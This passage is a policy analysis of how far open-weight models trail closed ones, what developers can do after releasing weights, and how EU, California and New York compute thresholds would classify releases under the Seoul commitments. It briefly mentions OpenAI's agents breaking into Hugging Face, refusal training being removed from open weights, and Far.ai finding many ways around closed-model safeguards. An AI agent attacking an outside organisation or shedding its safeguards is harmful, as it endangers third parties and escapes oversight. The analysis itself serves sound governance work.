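### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI's two figures for how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in early 2026, four months and eight points, don't seem to match. If the top score on its index rises by 15 points a year, four months is worth only

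15 × 4 / 12 = 5 points.

Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap in points runs from 7 to 11, which excludes 5. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch counted the months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model that scored slightly below an old leader, but within the margin of error, counted as having caught up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. At the same rate, that is 7.5 points, close to the measured gap.

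Eight points is therefore the better figure for deciding coverage. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for the period up to October 2025, was slightly smaller, at about seven points and three months. Both estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and because developers of closed models sometimes don't release their best models.

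The next table compares four open-weight models from signatories with a leading closed model available on the same day. It uses Epoch's scores from May 2026, which differ slightly from its July scores.

| Open-weight model | Signatory | Release | Score | Closed model | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 140.79 | Grok 4 (147.43) | 6.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu | 30 September 2025 | 141.38 | GPT-5 (150.00) | 8.6 |
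| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 22 December 2025 | 144.61 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19) | 9.6 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 11 February 2026 | 146.62 | GPT-5.3 Codex (155.89) | 9.3 |

None of the four models is frontier on the narrow reading, or on a broad reading with a five-point margin. An eight-point margin includes only gpt-oss-120b, and a ten-point margin includes all four. gpt-oss-120b falls within the eight-point margin partly because OpenAI released it two days before GPT-5. Once GPT-5 was out, gpt-oss-120b was 9.2 points behind. Most open models from signatories are much further behind. Mistral NeMo, released two months after the Seoul summit, was about 12 points below the leading model at the time.

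#### GLM-5.3

Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) launched a stronger candidate, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with Kimi K3, the best open-weight model. Claude Opus 5 scored 63, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each scored 61. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), which is based on Zhipu's announcements, places GLM-5.3 in the frontier range with the closed flagships.

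On the broad reading, GLM-5.3 was almost certainly frontier AI when Zhipu released it. It is more doubtful that it qualified on the narrow reading. The three-point gap is small, but GLM-5.3 was well behind the leaders in general knowledge, and the Seoul definition is about general-purpose models.

### The gap in hacking ability

A model can rank low overall and still be dangerously strong in one area, so the gap between open and closed models in cyber capability should be considered separately. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

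The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

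AISI warns against extending these results to other capabilities. It would therefore be wrong to convert the figure of four to seven months into five to nine points on a general index to decide whether the model is frontier. AISI also doesn't claim that open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Other measurements give broadly similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its cyber index.

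Zhipu's figures for GLM-5.3 are more mixed than either summary suggests. In the company's tests, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns a vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Sol 76.5. If a model could qualify by matching the leaders in one dangerous capability, GLM-5.3 would qualify through its ability to find vulnerabilities, but not through its ability to exploit them. A model six months behind the leaders can still be dangerous. Epoch reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

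### What a developer can still do after release

According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use the model, ban users or filter requests, because the copies run on private computers. The developer also can't withdraw the model. The published model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often train this away easily.

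Under promise I, signatories' risk assessments should consider "foreseeable use and misuse" and the "efficacy of implemented mitigations". It is foreseeable that someone will remove the safeguards from a popular open-weight model, and a developer that tests the model only with its safeguards in place won't learn what an attacker could do without them. A sound assessment of an open release therefore has to give little or no credit to any protection that users can remove.

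Foreseeable misuse also includes improvements that others make to a released model. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. That training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle another organisation could have made the same improvement. It would have needed a great deal of skill and computing power, since Zhipu used a large collection of simulated work environments. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have measured this potential for improvement.

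The phrase "across the AI lifecycle" still has some meaning after the weights are public. A developer can keep testing its own copy as better tools and training methods appear. If the model proves more dangerous than expected, the developer can warn governments and software companies, although it mostly can't add safeguards to keep risks below the thresholds, the example given in promise V. It can also use what it learns when deciding whether to publish the next model's weights. Monitoring an open model mainly helps other people prepare, whereas the developer of a closed model can use monitoring to correct the model itself.

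Developers can do little to correct a model once its weights are public, so they have to apply promise IV mostly before release. A developer could keep a model on its own servers for some months, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights only if the risk would be tolerable without the controls that hosting allows. The signatories agreed to consider the context of deployment, which changes when a hosted model becomes open. An assessment that relied on the developer's monitoring would not apply to the open release.

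### What the signatories have done

OpenAI published the clearest assessment of an open release in its model card for gpt-oss-120b. It adversarially fine-tuned a version of the model to estimate the worst an attacker might achieve, and reported that even this version did not reach the High threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because existing ones did nearly as well on most of the tests. Epoch's general scores are consistent with this, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which was already downloadable, scored 145.81, five points more than gpt-oss-120b.

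OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b as the Commitments would require for a frontier model, although it may not have met their definition of one. If it did not, the assessment went beyond what the Commitments, which are themselves voluntary, require.

**Meta** released two Llama 4 models openly in April 2025. The larger, Maverick, scored 69.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond by Meta's figures, 14 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro and level with GPT-4.5, so it was at most near the edge of what the broad reading covers. Meta's model card describes tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and Meta concludes that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. This is an assessment, but outsiders can't check it because the card doesn't give the scores behind that conclusion.

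Meta's Muse Spark was much closer to the frontier. When it was released in April 2026, it was 2.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta had cited Llama 3's openness in Seoul, but Epoch lists Muse Spark as available only through an API, so Meta kept control of the weights of the model for which its commitments were most likely to matter.

Zhipu treated GLM-5.3 more cautiously than its earlier models. It offered the model through its own services from 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August for additional safety evaluation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu gave selected security partners special access during those two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such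 a delay on safety grounds.

This looks like an attempt to keep promise I, and Zhipu did more than many developers of open models. But the partners' privileged access became much less useful once everybody had the weights. Zhipu also did not include a severe-risk assessment in the model card. The card contains cyber benchmark results, but no threshold to compare them with and no tests for biological risk. Zhipu admits in the card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A company that had set thresholds under promise II could have said how close this unexpected progress had brought the model to one of them.

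Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, and the non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was set. Chinese law requires a security assessment before many public AI services launch, but this does not replace the assessment promised in Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophic risks.

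The same applies to MiniMax, another Chinese signatory known for open-weight models. Neither MiniMax nor Mistral had a safety framework in December 2025, so there were no published thresholds for judging their releases. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images for other models and is too specialised to be frontier AI. It is useful to a business that wants a safe product, but an attacker can leave it out.

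NVIDIA has a framework, but it relies on a model's intended use, which works badly for open weights because NVIDIA's intentions don't limit what other people do with a model they have downloaded. An open-weight model made for customer service should be in the same category as an equally capable one made for research.

### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists three further-trained versions, 37 quantised versions and about 410,000 downloads in a month. Zhipu could not assess every modified copy, and the Commitments don't require it to, because the signatories made promises about "their" models and systems. Someone outside Zhipu who retrains the model has made no such promises, and the retrained version is no longer Zhipu's in any useful sense.

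The original developer still has a duty concerning these copies. Before release, it has to consider the kinds of modification it can foresee, including someone removing the safeguards or cheaply training the model for a harmful purpose. If someone else later improves the model in a way the developer couldn't have foreseen, the developer isn't in breach, but it should take that improvement into account in its next release.

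If another signatory modifies an open-weight model, that company has duties of its own. NVIDIA, for example, has built several of its Nemotron models by modifying Meta's Llama models. Once NVIDIA publishes such a model under its own name, the model counts as NVIDIA's, and the company should compare it with the leading models at the time. It can start from Meta's assessment, but Meta assessed a different model. A signatory that puts an open-weight model inside its own product is in a similar position, because the commitments cover systems as well as models. It is less clear whether a cloud company that only rents out computers running someone else's model has a "system" of its own.

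This leaves a gap. A signatory could publish a model ten months behind the frontier, which is outside the definition, and a company that never signed could train it until it matches the best models at hacking. Neither would have broken a promise, because the first had no covered model and the second had made no commitments. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests this could happen, at least if the second company were well equipped.

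A licence could fill part of the gap by requiring whoever modifies or hosts a model to assess it. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, IT之家 reports, and ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* describes the same clause. Such companies are few, and they are more likely than most to have safeguards already. The clause doesn't cover people who run the model at home, and criminals would ignore it.

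### Lighter duties or heavier ones?

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and he thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. AISI is much more worried about misuse, but it also acknowledges that open models have benefits. People can run an open model without sending their data to its developer, rely on it not to change, and use the weights for safety research. Heavy assessment requirements would fall hardest on small developers and could deprive users of these benefits.

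Some evidence also suggests that fears about particular models have been exaggerated. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive cyber tasks. DeepLearning.AI adds that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. However, reassuring results for one open model can soon become outdated. GLM-5.3 came out weeks later and scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Zhipu's tests, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3.

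Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's view overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August 2026 that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman has a commercial interest in this, since OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but neither fact makes his argument wrong. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix those weaknesses, whereas Zhipu can't fix copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

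Much of this disagreement is about what to compare an open model with. Meta's "uniquely enable" test implies that one more model adds little danger if a better one is already available. This reasoning is persuasive when the better model is also open, as Qwen3-235B was when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. It is much weaker when the better model is closed, because an attacker using a closed model has to get past its developer's monitoring and may lose access. The first open model to reach a dangerous level can therefore add a serious risk even if closed models reached that level six months earlier.

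The Seoul definition instead compares every model with the most advanced in the world, which are nearly always closed. On the narrow reading, it therefore usually leaves out the open model whose release would change an attacker's options most. This is a good reason to prefer the broad reading for open-weight models, with a margin of at least eight to ten points. The signatories set no separate, heavier standard for these models and didn't need to, because a developer that honestly assessed foreseeable misuse, and counted only the safeguards that would survive release, would already have to meet a higher standard before publishing weights than before offering API access.

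## Would the legal definitions adopted since have settled these cases?

Since the Seoul summit, the European Union, California and New York have each defined which AI models their laws on severe risks cover. These laws don't determine what the Commitments mean, and a voluntary promise can cover a model that a statute leaves out. But they show the effect of filling in details that the signatories omitted. Their definitions would have settled much of the dispute over when Google's duties began, but less about which models are at the frontier, because they rely heavily on training compute, which developers rarely publish.

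### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places some duties on every general-purpose model, such as having a copyright policy. The duties closest to the Seoul promises, to assess and reduce severe risks, apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Seoul footnote uses almost the same wording, so European officials have to apply a definition that is just as vague.

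The EU reduced the ambiguity by adding a numerical threshold. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. A company should estimate this figure before it starts the main training run, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed the threshold.

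The company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores or forecasts of them. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use its safeguards to argue for an exemption, because the Commission still considers a well-protected model dangerous.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. *Annex 13*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that part of the Act, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The Commission's earlier Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that weaker models may also pose systemic risks, for example because they have many users or good scaffolding.

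The guidelines give some support to the broad reading of the Seoul definition. The Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models, which suggests that a model can qualify by belonging to a leading group, without matching the single best. It also expects the required level to rise over time. But only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and neither the Court nor the Commission can decide what twenty companies meant in Seoul.

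### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, has a simpler test. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The definition doesn't include capability, and a company can't rebut it. The fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A draft federal bill, *The Frontier Act*, uses nearly the same definition.

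The Californian total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then releases updates that each add 4 × 10^24. The model becomes a frontier model with the third update, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26.

New York's RAISE Act began with a similar figure. One version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have included some small models that a compute threshold alone misses. New York later amended the bill to bring it closer to California's act.

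### Six releases compared

The table shows how each law would have applied if it had been in force on the day of release. "EU" means the class of models with systemic risk.

| Release | Seoul, narrow reading | Seoul, broad reading | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | Probably | Almost certainly | Unknown, but likely |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Yes | Yes | Yes, on capability | Unknown |
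| Llama 4 Maverick | No | Borderline | No, unless designated | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | Depends on the margin | No, unless designated | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Depends on measurement error | Yes | Probably, on capability | Unknown |

OpenAI first called **GPT-4.5** "not a frontier model", yet it is among the most likely of the six to meet both laws' compute tests. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 already qualifies under the EU rule, and GPT-4.5 was a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so GPT-4.5 would have needed roughly five times as many to pass California's threshold. That is plausible for what was then OpenAI's largest language model, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

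**GPT-4.1** has no published figure for training compute either. In California, OpenAI's argument that o3 was better would have been irrelevant, because the only question would have been whether GPT-4.1 passed the compute threshold. In the EU, if GPT-4.1 had passed 10^25 operations, OpenAI could have used the comparison with o3 as evidence, but it would have had to make its case to the Commission rather than just announce its conclusion.

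**Gemini 2.5 Pro** was one of the best models in the world, but nobody outside Google can say whether California's act would have covered it, because its training compute isn't public. The EU could have covered it without knowing the compute, since the model's results matched or exceeded those of its main rivals.

**Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b** are the only models in the table whose compute outsiders can estimate with much confidence, because their developers published the hours of chip time used. The Commission's guidelines give a formula for this:

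*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the share of that speed actually achieved. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b. With the Commission's own assumptions for that chip, 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, the total is

2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24.

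Meta's 2.38 million GPU-hours for Maverick give about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures are less than half the European threshold. Meta also trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, but the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train such a model.

So gpt-oss-120b, which had the clearest published assessment of any open release by a signatory, would have fallen outside the strictest duties of both laws. In the EU, it would still have counted as an ordinary general-purpose model, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 operations if the model generates language, or generates images or video from text.

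**GPT-6.1 Sol** is the cheaper model that OpenAI advertised as nearly equal to its flagship. The Commission could cite that claim as evidence of high-impact capabilities. In California, coverage would again depend on the model's training compute, which is unpublished.

#### Open licences

Under the EU AI Act, an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from any obligations. The Commitments likewise give the strongest models no special treatment for being open. For other models, a free and open-source licence removes some of the Act's documentation duties, but the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

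The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly and rejects licences that restrict use once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 4 has such a restriction, so Maverick would not have qualified for the exemption, whereas gpt-oss-120b probably would. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 is harder to classify because it requires a security review for very large companies. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety, but this one depends on revenue, which makes it look rather like a limit on scale. California's act has no separate rule for open weights.

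### What a compute line settles

With a fixed threshold for computing power, a company does not have to compare its model with rivals that do not exist yet. It chooses roughly how much computing power to use before training begins, so it can work out in advance whether the model will exceed the threshold. The model also stays within the Californian definition if a competitor releases something better seven weeks later.

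The number is approximate, because the Commission lets companies estimate their compute with a margin of error of 30 per cent. A reported figure of 8 × 10^24 could therefore mean a true figure of up to 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. The number also depends on what companies include. In the EU they should count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even if they later discard the data, but not failed experiments that only gave their researchers information.

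The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page inviting public comment, lists the qualities California's legislators want in a definition. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that a model will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

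California's act doesn't fix this. The report that a developer must publish with a new frontier model covers details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. If a company publishes no report, the public can't tell whether the model fell below the compute threshold or the company broke the law. In the EU, a company whose model passes the EU's own threshold must tell the Commission the model's training compute to two significant digits, so at least one outsider knows the figure.

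The EU also has an authority that can question developers. The Commission's AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The British government, by contrast, could only say that it expected the Seoul signatories to keep their commitments.

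### What a compute line misses

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as not a frontier model, and exempted GPT-5, which debuted in first place on Epoch's index.

The main reason is that companies have found other ways to improve their models. Caputo argues that most rules for frontier AI assume progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, and that "reasoning" at run time weakens this assumption. Caputo thinks the EU would have to stretch the phrase about cumulative training compute quite far to cover gains from run-time reasoning. Both laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, which is easier to cover because it changes the model's weights.

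The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calls the individual model a poor target for regulation, both for the same reason and because of scaffolding, the software built around a model. California's compute test applies only to the model, whereas the Seoul definition also includes systems.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, and can then cover too many models as well as miss some it should cover. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. At the end of July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

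The remedy is to revise the number, which is easier under the European law than under California's. The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that an agency can update a definition far more easily than a legislature can, but that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court.

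### Previews

The laws are much clearer than the Commitments about provisional releases. Under the EU's AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially in the EU, even for free. The Commission's examples include offering a model through an API or a web chatbot. The Act exempts models used for research or prototyping only until they are placed on the market. If Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to European users in March 2025, the model would have met this definition even though Google called it "experimental".

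California law defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This matches the distinction drawn earlier between testers and users. Google could still make its earlier argument about collecting feedback, though the argument is weak for a model in general use.

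California's law also sets a deadline, which the Seoul signatories left out. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and must state how far outside evaluators were involved. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the law would have required Google to publish all of this by 25 March 2025, including an answer to PauseAI's question about outside testers.

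The EU's rules would have given the public less information. They require developers to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on their models, so Google could have met that requirement without publishing a model card.

### Updates and modified copies

In the EU, a model's lifecycle begins with the main pretraining run and includes everything its developer does to it afterwards. The March, May and June versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro would count as one model if they came from the same run. So would the updates to GPT-5.2 that OpenAI described only in release notes. A company therefore can't avoid its duties by calling an update a new model and comparing it with stronger rivals. It has to keep assessing the risks, with more thorough checks at intervals and before important decisions. The Commission does not specify how large a change must be to require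 a more thorough check.

California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" version but doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer has to explain in its own framework how it decides what qualifies, which leaves much of the decision to the company. Critics of a release note would have a published rule to cite but would still have to argue about what "substantially" means.

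The two laws differ more when somebody else modifies a model. In the EU, the modifier normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, that is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The Commission admits that few modifications are this large now. However, the one-third rule is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that used little compute but made an open model much better at hacking might therefore count.

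California's definition probably wouldn't close the gap described in the case of open-weight models. To be a "frontier developer" there, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that downloads someone else's model and retrains it for a small fraction of the cost falls outside the definition.

### Internal use

The laws only partly settle whether models that a company uses internally are covered. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that keeps a chatbot running could qualify. A model that helps researchers design its successor less clearly qualifies, although this may be one of the riskier uses.

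California excludes internal use from its definition of "deploy" but regulates it separately. A large developer must cover the risks of internal use in its framework, and must review its assessments before deciding to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, which the public has no right to see. The act doesn't specify how much use is extensive, so OpenAI's large-scale hacking test in July 2026 would raise the same question under this wording as it did under OpenAI's own rules.

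The clearest wording is in the bill introduced in the New York State Senate in March 2025, which defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, except as reasonably necessary for training, developing or evaluating it. An employee's use of a model for ordinary work would thus have triggered the same duties as a customer's use, while a researcher's testing would not. This definition would fit the Seoul commitments well, but New York amended the bill before the law was final, so it is better treated as a good draft of a rule than as the law itself.

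### The case for a capability test

The weaknesses of compute as a measure are a good reason to keep a definition based on what a model can do. The size of a training run does not in itself help an attacker, and the table shows how compute can be misleading. OpenAI also still uses capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework alongside the legal definitions. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a definition can miss risky models if it is too narrow and burden harmless ones if it is too broad.

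The usual objection to defining frontier models by capability is that nobody can measure capability before a model exists, and that companies run most of the tests. This is a serious problem when a capability test stands alone, as it does in the Commitments. The EU's definition is more workable because it provisionally classifies models by compute, requires developers to justify exceptions, and lets the Commission reject them. The signatories could copy the first two parts without any new law by agreeing that a general-purpose model counts as frontier if it exceeds a stated amount of compute, or is within a stated distance of the leader on a public index, unless its developer publishes evidence that it isn't frontier. OpenAI would then have had to publish such evidence to exempt GPT-4.1, rather than just a sentence.
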